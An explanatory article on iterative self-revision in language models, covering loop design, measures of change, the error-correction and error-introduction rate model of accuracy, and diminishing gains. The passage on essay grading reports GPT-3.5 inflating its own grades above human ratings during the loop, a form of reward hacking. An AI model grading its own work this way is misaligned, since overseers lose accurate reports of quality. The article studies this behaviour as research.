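# Repeated self-revision in language models: how answers change from round to round

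## How a critique-and-revise loop works and how its course is measured

In repeated self-revision, a large language model, a program that is trained on text and answers written requests, writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, then does the same to the new version. People use the method to polish prose and repair code. Some AI developers also use it to make training data, as in constitutional AI, which trains a model on answers it has revised against written principles. Each pass of criticism and rewriting is called a round, with the first answer counted as round 0. The sequence of drafts from the first answer to the last revision is called a trajectory.

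In an example from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the restaurant review "The food was amazing, I loved it!!" into a very negative one, then revised it over two rounds. GPT-4 first wrote "The food was atrocious, I absolutely hated it!" In its critique, it rated this draft as already very negative but ended with an instruction to go further. In round 1, it therefore wrote a longer review, in which the food was "so abysmal, it was a nightmare to even taste it". In its second critique, it rated the new review the same way and ended with the same instruction. In round 2, it wrote "The food was absolutely revolting, I couldn't even stomach a single bite!"

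The log also includes GPT-4's critique of that last draft, which is mistaken. GPT-4 criticized the draft for containing "amazing" and "loved it", which appear in the original review but not in the draft. Round 0 had arguably completed the task already, and whether the two later rounds improved on it depends on the measure used.

### The loop in notation

Let x be the request, M the model, yₜ the draft after t rounds and fₜ the critique of that draft. The loop is then:

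y₀ = M(x)

fₜ = M(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, yₜ, fₜ)

The last two lines repeat until a preset number of rounds has run or a critique contains a signal to stop. Each of the three jobs has its own prompt. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same draft can lead to different revisions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore write the revision in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* as a draw from a probability distribution rather than a fixed function. The temperature setting controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the output is nearly deterministic.

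The general loop in this form goes back to Self-Refine, in which Madaan and colleagues ran it for at most four rounds on seven tasks, with no extra training. The gains were large on tasks measured by preference. With GPT-4, the share of dialogue responses that won the comparison rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, as judged by GPT-4 itself. Blind human raters, who were the paper's own authors, also chose the refined responses more often, 48% to 20%, with the rest ties. On grade-school mathematics, the gains were 0, 0.2 and 0.2 percentage points for the three models tested. The critiques explain much of this, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good.

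One much larger mathematics gain in the same paper is somewhat suspect. When the prompt contained plain instructions instead of worked examples, revision raised ChatGPT's score from 22.1% to 59.0%. Much of that gain came from adding a return statement, which 71% of the initial programs lacked. A better first prompt might have achieved the same. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), classify such comparisons as unfair because they start from weaker answers than the model could have given.

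Self-Refine still does not reliably improve answers to hard reasoning problems when used with later models. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one round of it on number puzzles, word sorting, chess and competition mathematics. Mean accuracy fell from 30% to 25% with GPT-4o-mini, from 73% to 70% with o3-mini and from 69% to 61% with DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 34% to 36% with GPT-4o. These figures probably understate what Self-Refine can do on other tasks, because the paper chose problem types on which older self-correction methods fail and used Self-Refine as a baseline for its own method.

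### Design choices that change the trajectory

Pipelines differ in how much of the past they show the model. Self-Refine in fact uses a longer version of the third line above:

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

In some designs, the model sees every earlier draft and critique, which is meant to keep it from repeating its mistakes. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), a study of how models favour their own output, the model sees only the latest draft or critique at each step. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) uses a compromise in which each round condenses several drafts into a summary of limited length and drops the earlier text.

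If the model receives only the last draft and the instruction never changes, every round applies the same operation to the previous round's output. Without random variation, a draft that comes back unchanged once will then come back unchanged in every later round. Such a draft is a fixed point of that operation. If the model receives the full history instead, its input grows every round even when the draft stays the same, so a later round may still change the draft.

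Jiang and colleagues tested whether seeing the history helps a model revise. They took loops in which a model had just repeated one of its earlier failed drafts and deleted everything except the current draft and the feedback on it. For two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, this raised the chance that the next draft would be new by 42 and 49 percentage points. Final success rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%, so escaping repetition often did not lead to a correct answer. With other models and tasks, deletion sometimes made repetition worse. These results give mixed support at best to the theory behind showing the full history.

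When one model both writes and judges, the gap between its grades and human ratings can also depend on how much history each role sees. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited and graded college application essays over five rounds. Its grades diverged clearly from human ratings when both roles saw the same number of past rounds. When one role saw more past rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

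The wording of the instruction matters too, even when it stays the same in every round. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran models for eleven rounds, giving them only their own last output and one fixed sentence of instruction. On difficult mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B ended at about 82% when told to give more detail on each step, about 34% when told to "improve" the solution, and no more than 16% when told to "refine" it. A Gemini model with access to the true answers graded the outputs. The exact figures are rough because there were only 50 problems per domain, but the differences between instructions are large.

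Some loops skip the written critique and go straight to a new draft, which Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement. Madaan and colleagues compared specific critiques, generic critiques and no critique. In the review-rewriting task, the scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0 respectively, the last because the model tended to repeat itself or make unrelated changes without a critique. For making code faster, the difference was small, with scores of 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. A critique helps only if it is right, however. In 35 failed cases that Madaan and colleagues read by hand, 33% had feedback that put the error in the wrong place, 61% had feedback that proposed a bad fix, and only 6% failed because the model misapplied a good suggestion.

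Loops also differ in whether they use outside feedback. Intrinsic self-correction means revision without help from a correct answer, test result, tool or other model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) groups sources of outside feedback into separate critique models, which write suggestions, and environments or evaluators, which return observations, scores or pass/fail results. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that a gain with outside feedback does not show that the model can find its own mistakes.

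In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's gain from revising mathematics answers rose from 0 to 4.8 points when the loop revised only the wrong ones. Part of this benefit is automatic, because a loop that leaves correct answers alone can't break them. In practice, no user knows which answers are wrong.

Models can also revise using outside feedback, such as the results of running a program's tests, and the survey by Kamoi and colleagues found self-correction effective where such feedback is reliable. But good feedback is not always enough. Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models an exact list of every remaining violation in tasks such as hitting a precise word count. After up to eight rounds, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better first drafts don't fully explain the gap, since Llama 3.1 8B finished 42.5 to 77.1 points ahead of three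 other small models when all started from identical drafts. Exact feedback is nearly sufficient for the strongest models, while weak models are limited mainly by their ability to act on it.

The main experiments combine these choices in different ways. The table includes a study of scientific abstracts by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*

| Study | What the model sees when revising | Written critique | Outside signal | Rounds |
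|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | Request, all drafts and critiques | Yes | None in the main tests | Up to 4 |
| Pan and colleagues | Current essay and feedback, with one or three past rounds | Yes, with grades | None | 5 |
| Javaji and colleagues | Last output and a fixed instruction | No | None | 11 |
| Wu and colleagues | Last draft, paper title and a fixed instruction | No | None | 10 |
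| Jiang and colleagues | Task, current draft and retained history | No, a rule-based report instead | Exact list of violations | Up to 8 |

### Rethinking inside one answer, and rounds of training

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, also recheck their results, but they do so within a single answer, without being handed a finished draft or a new instruction. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, located every candidate answer in the working of eight such models on mathematics problems. Over 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous candidate, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. Everything after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. These figures do not carry over to separate rounds, where the model is prompted to find fault.

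The line between revision loops and reasoning is not perfectly sharp. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a method that, for a fixed number of rounds, feeds a model's whole chain of reasoning back to it with the word "Wait" added, which turns the reasoning into a revision loop.

Repeated training changes a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, while a revision loop changes only the text in front of the model. After ten rounds on one essay, the model starts the next with the same parameters. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) therefore classifies systems such as SCoRe, which learns to correct itself through reinforcement learning, as learned correction. Javaji and colleagues compare bad revision loops to model collapse, the decay of models trained repeatedly on machine-written text, but the comparison is loose because their loops involve no training.

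### Correctness, scores and distance

The simplest way to measure a trajectory is to check whether each draft is correct, by comparing it with an answer key, running the code, or checking it against the rules. The resulting curve also depends on when the loop stops. Jiang and colleagues stop at the first fully correct draft, so their success curves can only rise, while Javaji and colleagues run every round regardless, so theirs can fall. Differences between the two studies' curves therefore reflect the protocols more than the models.

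Most writing has no answer key, so a judge scores each draft. The judge may be a person, a second language model, or a preference model, which developers train on comparisons between answers. The score is useful only to the extent that it matches what people want. Madaan and colleagues reported that GPT-4's choices had an 82% correlation with human choices for rewritten reviews and 68% for acronyms.

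Distance between successive texts needs no judge at all. Wu and colleagues count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one draft into the next, and divide by the length of the longer draft:

Δₜ = EditDistance(yₜ, yₜ₊₁) / max(|yₜ|, |yₜ₊₁|)

The change in each round can be measured by dividing the number of changed characters by the length of the text, so 30 changed characters in a 1,500-character abstract give a score of 0.02. When GPT-5.5 polished 50 abstracts at temperature zero, the average score fell from 0.0592 in the first round to 0.0003 in the tenth.

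Edit distance measures changes in spelling rather than meaning, so Javaji and colleagues convert each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and take 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Comparing a draft with the previous one gives the size of the latest step, and comparing it with the first answer gives the overall change. The two can differ considerably. In their idea-writing task, the steps became small by the fifth draft, yet Claude Sonnet 4's final ideas were at a distance of 0.734 from its first ones when the prompt asked for novelty. Neither number measures distance from the request, which the first answer may already have missed.

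A small distance means that the text is stable, but a stable text can be wrong. Of the failed word-count trajectories that Jiang and colleagues recorded, 55.4% ended with three identical drafts in a row, even though the model had an exact report of what was still wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that distance does not measure quality, so they had a Gemini model compare versions of ten abstracts, and it preferred the final version every time. This is decent evidence that revision improves abstracts, but ten texts and one machine judge are weak evidence for any broader claim.

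Scores can also overstate quality. In the essay experiment, Pan and colleagues had human annotators grade each draft without seeing the other rounds. With GPT-3.5, the model's own grades rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human grades dropped in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave grades close to the human ones, so the inflation came from taking part in the loop and not from machine grading itself. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human grades rose for later drafts.

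In Javaji and colleagues' programming task, the three measures diverged. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B passed the most tests with their first answers, up to 90%, and often fell to near zero by the fourth draft. The drafts hardly changed in meaning after the first revision, and a Gemini judge's readability score for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 8.64 to 9.10 when the prompt asked for readable code. Some of the drop in test passes may be an artefact, because the models could no longer see the original problem, and a test fails any rewrite that changes a required name or format. Still, the distance between drafts or the readability score alone would not have revealed the drop.

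Even a formal check can miss errors that revision introduces. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) studies loops that translate ordinary language into formal logic and keep a new version only if an automatic prover's results do not get worse. On one dataset, e-SNLI, the third round made some correct translations wrong and corrected none. Accuracy of meaning fell from 64.0% to 63.0%, although the prover's results on the kept versions never got worse.

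## The two rates that determine accuracy over repeated rounds

A round of revision can change the accuracy of a set of answers only by correcting wrong answers or making right answers wrong. The error correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that a round corrects, and the error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If both rates stay the same in every round, they determine where accuracy ends up and how quickly it gets there.

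### The accuracy curve

Let Aₜ be the accuracy after t rounds. The right answers after the next round are the old right answers that survived plus the old wrong answers that the model fixed:

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ × (1 − EIR) + (1 − Aₜ) × ECR

For a single round, this is just arithmetic, and it holds exactly for any set of answers whose changes have been counted. It becomes a prediction when we assume that the same two rates also apply to later rounds.

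Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, then in each round of revision changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. In the first round, it spoils 35 answers and corrects 60, so accuracy rises from 70% to 72.5%. In the second round, it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct, so accuracy rises less, to 74.4%. After the third round, accuracy is 75.8%.

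Accuracy stops changing when fixes and breakages balance. Setting A × EIR equal to (1 − A) × ECR and solving for A gives the accuracy limit:

A* = ECR / (ECR + EIR)

In the example, the limit is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Subtracting A* from both sides of the first equation shows how fast accuracy approaches it:

Aₜ₊₁ − A* = (1 − EIR − ECR) × (Aₜ − A*)

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor, and after t rounds:

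Aₜ = A* + (1 − EIR − ECR)ᵗ × (A₀ − A*)

The factor in the example is 0.75, so the distance to the limit shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, then to 5.6, and is about 0.6 after ten rounds. The limit depends only on the ratio of the two rates, and the speed at which accuracy approaches it depends on their sum. If both rates were ten times smaller, the limit would still be 80%, but accuracy would be only 72.2% after ten rounds.

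Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this curve for language models in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They took their two measures from their earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The confidence level (CL) is the share of right answers that survive a round, so it equals 1 − EIR, and the critique score (CS) is the same as ECR. In their notation, the limit is CS/(1 − CL + CS) and the factor is CL − CS. They call the limit an upper bound, which is true only if accuracy starts below it.

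Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models and eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. They measured the two rates in a single round, drew the predicted curve and compared it with five actual rounds. In each round, the prompt repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer. The predicted and actual curves were close. However, the team ran only some of the 64 possible combinations, mainly two small models across the datasets and all eight models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. They also judged the fit by comparing plots.

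Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, solved the same equations and measured how well the predictions fit. For a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the predicted limits on five mathematics benchmarks differed from the actual final accuracies by 2.88 percentage points on average, and by no more than 0.1 points on three of the five. Some of this agreement may be automatic, because Wang and colleagues define the limit for a dataset using rates counted while the loop runs on that dataset. When accuracy stays flat over a long run, fixes and breakages nearly cancel, so the formula will return roughly the run's average accuracy, whatever produced it. Measuring the rates in one round and using them to predict later rounds, as in the 2025 experiment, is a fairer test.

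Yang and colleagues also varied the starting accuracy from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points, by replacing Llama3-8B's first answers with planted ones. Accuracy converged to the same value every time, as the formula predicts.

The factor is usually between 0 and 1, so accuracy moves steadily toward the limit without passing it. If EIR and ECR add up to more than 1, the factor is negative and accuracy jumps from one side of the limit to the other. Yang and colleagues rule this case out because a model should be more likely to end with the right answer if it starts from one. But their own 2024 data include an exception: when prompted to look for errors in its BoolQ answers, Llama3-8B corrected 62.3% of the wrong ones and made 45.4% of the right ones wrong. These rates are close to what a model would produce if it switched between yes and no mostly regardless of which was right.

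### When another round helps

A round raises accuracy if it fixes more answers than it breaks:

(1 − A) × ECR > A × EIR

Dividing both sides by (1 − A) × EIR gives:

ECR/EIR > A/(1 − A)

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, recommend running another round only when this condition holds. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derived the same condition independently. It holds exactly when accuracy is below its limit. If the rates are constant and the factor is positive, accuracy will therefore keep moving in the same direction as in the first round, whether that was up or down.

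Suppose another model starts at 90% accuracy and in each round breaks 3% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the first round breaks 27 and fixes 15, so accuracy falls to 88.8%. It falls to 87.8% after the second round and continues toward a limit of 83.3%. By the ratio of ECR to EIR, this model is a better reviser than the one that started at 70% (five versus four), but it still loses accuracy because at 90% the ratio has to be above nine for accuracy to rise.

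| Accuracy before the round | ECR must be more than this many times EIR | Highest EIR at which an ECR of 20% breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 8.6% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.2% |

Reitich adds that ECR cannot exceed 100%, so at 95% accuracy, any EIR above 1/19, or about 5.3%, must lower accuracy. Self-revision is therefore least promising where models are already accurate, even if they rarely change correct answers to wrong ones.

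In the 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues, one round of revision raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 71.0% to 78.1% and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. The rates they measured imply limits of about 84% for Llama3-8B and 88% for GPT-4 Turbo. Revision helped the weaker model because it started below its limit, and hurt the stronger one because it started above its limit.

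A prompt can also raise ECR and still lower accuracy over repeated rounds. Replacing a prompt that repeated the question with one that told Llama3-8B to find errors raised its ECR on GSM8K from 44.9% to 47.9%, but also raised its EIR from 8.3% to 22.3%. These rates imply that the accuracy limit dropped from about 84% to 68%, below the model's starting accuracy. When Yang and colleagues asked the same model "Are you sure?" on the same dataset in their 2025 paper, its accuracy similarly fell over successive rounds and levelled off below where it had started.

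For strong models, estimates of the limit are quite sensitive to small changes in EIR. If ECR is 15%, an EIR of 0.5% gives a limit of 96.8%, while an EIR of 1% gives 93.8%. On 1,000 questions with 900 right answers, these two rates differ by four or five broken answers. A test of a few hundred questions can't reliably tell them apart, so it may not show whether a model at 95% is above or below its limit.

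### What a flat curve hides

At the 80% limit in the first example, the loop is still changing answers. Each round makes 5% of the 800 right answers wrong and corrects 20% of the 200 wrong ones, which is 40 in each direction. So 8% of all answers change between right and wrong every round, while the number of right answers stays at 800. The answer to a given question may be right after round 10 and wrong after round 11, even though overall accuracy is the same.

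A flat total can also mean that revision neither fixed nor broke any answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reports both cases on the same 1,319 GSM8K problems. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after revision, with no fixes or breakages, because the procedure kept the old answer unless the model generated a clear request to change it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, with 27 fixes and 31 breakages. Some of these changes may have little to do with criticism, because the model generated text partly at random and about half of its first attempts reached a length limit before the reasoning was finished.

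Accuracy before and after a round is therefore not enough to work out the two rates. Reitich gives the example of a published test by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the round fixed between 0 and 9 of them and broke between 8 and 17 others. ECR could be anything from 0% to 100%. To measure the rates, developers have to record whether each answer was right before and after the round.

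### A perfect checker

If a checker always recognises a right answer and protects it from revision, EIR is zero. The limit is then 100% for any ECR above zero, and the formula becomes:

Aₜ = 1 − (1 − ECR)ᵗ × (1 − A₀)

A model that starts at 70%, fixes 20% of its remaining errors per round and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one would reach 90.2% after five rounds and 96.8% after ten. Yang and colleagues simulated this by using the answer key to freeze each answer as soon as it was right. Accuracy rose well above the limit of ordinary self-revision and followed the predicted curve. It rose because frozen answers couldn't become wrong and the model could keep retrying the others until it happened to be right. The gain is therefore little evidence about whether the model can recognise its own mistakes.

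Accuracy tends to 100% only if every error has some chance of being fixed. If a model misunderstands a question in the same way every time, protecting its right answers won't help with that question. A checker can also consistently miss some errors. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models loops with such a checker. The errors it can detect shrink by a fixed fraction each round, but more rounds don't reduce the undetected errors unless fixing the detectable ones happens to reduce them too.

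### Whether the rates stay constant

The formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally fixable, which is unlikely. Suppose that a model has 100 wrong answers, of which it can fix half with probability 0.5 per round and the other half never, and that EIR is zero. The first round fixes 25 answers on average, so ECR is 25%. Of the 75 answers that are still wrong, only 25 are fixable. The second round fixes 12.5 of them on average, so ECR falls to 17%. In the third round it falls to 10%.

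The model has not changed in this example, but it has corrected the easy errors, so hard ones make up more of those that remain. A long-run forecast based on the first round would be badly wrong. If the 100 errors came from a model that started at 70% accuracy, constant rates would imply a rise to 100%, but accuracy would stop at 85%.

EIR can change for the same reason. Right answers that are easily changed tend to become wrong in early rounds, and those that remain are more stable. But newly corrected answers may easily become wrong again, and newly wrong ones may be easy to correct, so the pools of right and wrong answers may also gain answers that change easily. The overall direction is hard to predict without data.

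The mathematics in the 2025 paper allows for this. Yang and colleagues give each question its own pair of fixed rates, which is reasonable when the model sees only its latest answer. They define the rates for a whole dataset as averages over its questions, weighted by how likely each one is to be right or wrong in that round. These weights change from round to round, so the averages can change even if no question's own rates do. Yang and colleagues assume that the averages stay constant and support this with data from Llama3-8B, whose rates were nearly flat over several rounds. This evidence is useful but comes from one model.

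The experiment with planted answers is also inconclusive. If each question has its own fixed rates, it usually has its own limit too, and the final accuracy is the average of these limits. That average would be the same from any starting point, even if the rates for the whole dataset changed between rounds.

Other experiments suggest that some errors are harder to fix than others. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected about 20% of its errors in the first round and made almost no further progress. A constant ECR of 20% would have brought the total to 49% after three rounds. GPT-3.5 and Claude continued to improve through the third round, reaching 68% and 61%. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often fix a slip by checking its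 arithmetic, but it has to start again if its approach was wrong. This explanation is plausible, but with so few models compared, other differences between them could also account for the results.

There is also less reason to expect constant rates when the model sees its earlier answers, because its input then changes every round. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) had six models revise their answers for up to five rounds, with all their previous answers in view. When the models wrote free-form answers, most fixes came in the first one or two rounds, while breakages became more common later. Accuracy often rose and then levelled off or fell. When the models chose from a list of options, they rarely changed their answers in either direction.

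A single pair of constant rates with a positive factor can't produce a curve that rises and then falls. But Rahmani and colleagues plot averages over models, and a quick rise in some models combined with a slow decline in others would produce the same shape. Their findings are good evidence against using one pair of rates for all models and rounds, but weaker evidence that an individual model's rates change. An earlier version of Liu and Meng's paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, defines a separate EIR and ECR for each round, so its definitions don't assume constant rates. This approach is safer in practice, but it means that measuring one round isn't enough to forecast the rest.

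### New tasks and chains of different steps

Reitich tested whether rates measured on some tasks predict the results on others. In most of these experiments, a model solved a problem again after reading another model's worked solution, rather than revising its own. The same two rates can be calculated by using the model's independent answer as the starting point.

The rates depended heavily on which model wrote the solutions and which model received them. On 500 arithmetic problems, giving Mistral's solutions to Llama 3.2 corrected 32 wrong answers but made 114 correct answers wrong, so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Giving Llama 3.2's solutions to Mistral corrected 263 and made 10 wrong, raising accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. An EIR or ECR therefore describes a particular step, prompt and set of tasks, not a fixed trait of a model.

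The predictions were fairly good for new problems of the same kind. Reitich generated three samples of arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, measured the rates at each level on two samples, and predicted accuracy on the third. The average error was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points when Llama 3.2 read its own worked solutions, the case closest to self-revision, and 2.7 to 5.1 points when the two models were different.

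Predictions became much worse when the mix of problems changed. With Llama 3.2 helping Mistral, predictions from one pair of rates for all difficulty levels were off by an average of 0.8 points on the original mix, but 7.1 points on sets with only one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points. The low error on the original mix was partly luck, because errors at different levels cancelled out. A developer who measures EIR and ECR on a general benchmark and then deploys the loop on mostly hard questions could easily misjudge the size of the effect, and possibly its direction.

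Rough predictions can still be enough to decide whether to apply an extra step. With Mistral helping Llama 3.2, the measured rates predicted a loss in accuracy at every level of complexity. Average accuracy was 84.9% without the extra step and 64.9% when Reitich always applied it. This was an easy case, however. GSM8K problems have no complexity labels, so Reitich tried to sort them by features such as length and number of sentences, but these gave only weak guidance on where an extra step would help.

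Many pipelines chain different steps, such as a rewrite followed by a check. The recurrence extends to them if each step uses its own rates:

A₂ = A₁ × (1 − EIR₂) + (1 − A₁) × ECR₂

Here, EIR₂ and ECR₂ are the second step's rates. If developers measure them on answers that did not come from the first step, the calculation assumes that the second step treats all right answers alike, whether they were right from the start or corrected by the first step. It makes the same assumption about wrong answers. The formula for repeated self-revision with constant rates also makes these assumptions, since it does not account for how an answer became right or wrong.

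Reitich tested the assumption on a chain of two steps. Mistral revised its answers after reading Llama 3.2's solutions, and a third model, Qwen 2.5, then checked the results and replaced those it judged wrong. Within a single sample, the combined rates of the two steps were close to the changes counted directly from start to finish, though the match was closer for some types of problem than for others. On one new sample, predictions from a single set of rates for all problem types missed the final accuracy by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 points on the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type reduced these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points. The errors may well accumulate over longer chains, which Reitich did not test.

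## Diminishing gains after the first round

Revision has diminishing gains when each round adds less than the one before. If Sₜ is the score after round t, the gain from that round is:

gₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁

Gains are diminishing when each is positive but smaller than the last, as in a score that goes 70, 75, 77, 78. At a plateau they are about zero, as in 70, 75, 75, 75, and in a decline they are negative, as in 70, 75, 73, 72. The first round brings most or all of the benefit in all three cases, but further rounds help only when gains are diminishing.

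The accuracy formula shows that gains usually shrink even when ECR and EIR stay constant, because fewer errors remain. Diminishing gains therefore don't necessarily mean that a model gets worse at revising. Comparing each gain with the number of errors that were left to fix is useful for this reason.

### How gains are spread over the rounds

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 34 models answer 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and then revise their answers for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 graded each draft against a checklist of about ten yes/no questions, and a draft passed only if it met every item. In the self-revision test, the models received no feedback and could stop whenever they judged their answer good enough.

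The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 29.5% to 31.3%. Twenty of the 34 models finished below their starting score, 13 of them by less than a point (fewer than ten problems). Most of the gain or loss came in the first round. The 11 proprietary reasoning models gained an average of 1.0 point in the first round and 0.2 points in the next three combined. The other 23 models lost an average of 0.6 points in the first round and then barely changed.

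| Model and feedback | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no feedback | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no feedback | 18.7% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1, no feedback | 23.4% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, list of failed items | 18.7% | 81.7% | 94.3% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

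Scores level off in later rounds partly because models can choose to stop revising, after which their scores can't change. Most models stopped after two or three rounds on average. The averages also combine fields with different results. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law, while most models improved little or got worse in science and mathematics.

The strict pass mark can also make a decline look like a plateau, because an answer that already fails one checklist item can get much worse without affecting the pass rate. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate barely changed in the first two rounds, going from 8.1% to 8.6%. But Lee and colleagues also counted changes between correct and incorrect, apparently for single checklist items, and by that count the correct share fell from about 45% to 33%.

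Gains on individual curves rarely shrink as smoothly as the definition suggests. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had three small reasoning models revise their working for three rounds on four sets of questions. The gains shrank every round in only one of the 12 resulting curves. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 points in each of the first two rounds and 1.8 in the third. On general reasoning questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 51.7% to 48.2%. Averaged over all 12 curves, the gains did shrink, from 0.9 points to 0.2 and then 0.1, but this average is a poor guide to what the next round will do for a particular model and task.

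Gains shrank most steadily in *GIER* (Dewri, 2025), which gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of common flaws, such as missing evidence. In each of five rounds, the model scored its answer against each description, explained the scores and revised the answer. In one task, it had to pick out the sentences of a privacy policy that answered a question. Its recall, the share of relevant sentences it found, rose from 45% before revision to 52%, 58%, 63%, 65% and 66%. The first three rounds accounted for 18 of the 21 percentage points gained.

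Over the same rounds, precision, the share of chosen sentences that were relevant, fell from 68% to 53%. A model can always raise recall by choosing more sentences, so the recall curve alone overstates the improvement. The harmonic mean of the two average scores, which penalises a low value in either, rose only from about 0.54 to 0.59. Much of the recall gain came from one instruction, the description of incomplete coverage. When Dewri removed it, final recall was 48.5% lower and precision 35.8% higher than with the full method.

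Recall followed a similar pattern on a second task, in which GPT-4.1 had to quote the evidence for a scientific claim, rising from 74% to 86% in three rounds and ending at 85%. On a third task, which compared the model's reasoning with human explanations, revision brought no gain. Each task had only 100 examples, so differences of a point or two between late rounds mean little.

Sometimes even the first round of revision doesn't help. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with having the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, none of the five models did significantly better by revising, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse, scoring 80.9% against 82.9%. On a task of rating film reviews from 1 to 10, revision increased the squared error of all five models by 8%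 to 29%. The prompt may explain part of this increase, because it presented the first answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. A more neutral prompt made the increase smaller.

Tao and colleagues then ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 for up to five passes on the multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured the gain in bits:

ΔIₖ = log₂(pₖ / pₖ₋₁)

Here pₖ is the share of repeated runs that give the right answer after step k. If that share rises from 50% to 80%, the gain is 0.68 bits. This measure is a rescaling of accuracy, as the paper acknowledges, so it adds no evidence beyond the accuracy figures. When a model revised its own answer, the gain was near zero from the first step, which is a plateau rather than a diminishing gain. A model did gain from seeing a stronger model's answer, but only in the first step.

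### Why later rounds add less

One likely cause is that models fix easy errors first. The best evidence comes from the guided version of RefineBench, which tells the model exactly which checklist items its last draft failed. Claude Opus 4.1 cut the number of failing answers by 77% in the first round, then by 69%, 51% and 43% in the next three. If all failures had been equally easy to fix, these percentages would have stayed about the same. The feedback was equally specific in every round, so poor criticism can't explain the decline in these percentages.

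In code repair, wrong outputs and slow programs tend to persist more than crashes do. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models up to ten attempts, with error messages and failed test cases as feedback. They counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests. For Python, the models fixed 83% of crashes, 34% of wrong outputs and 19% of programs that ran too slowly. Wrong outputs and slow programs made up about 95% of all failures, partly because an error that survives an attempt is counted again in the next one.

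Gains may also shrink because the model has the same blind spots when it critiques an answer as when it writes one. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without marking which items it had failed, its pass rate rose to 75.8%, compared with 31.3% when it revised alone. The model could evidently make many of the necessary changes once it was told what the answer should contain. The comparison probably exaggerates the role of blind spots, though, because the checklists are based largely on reference answers and can reveal part of the solution.

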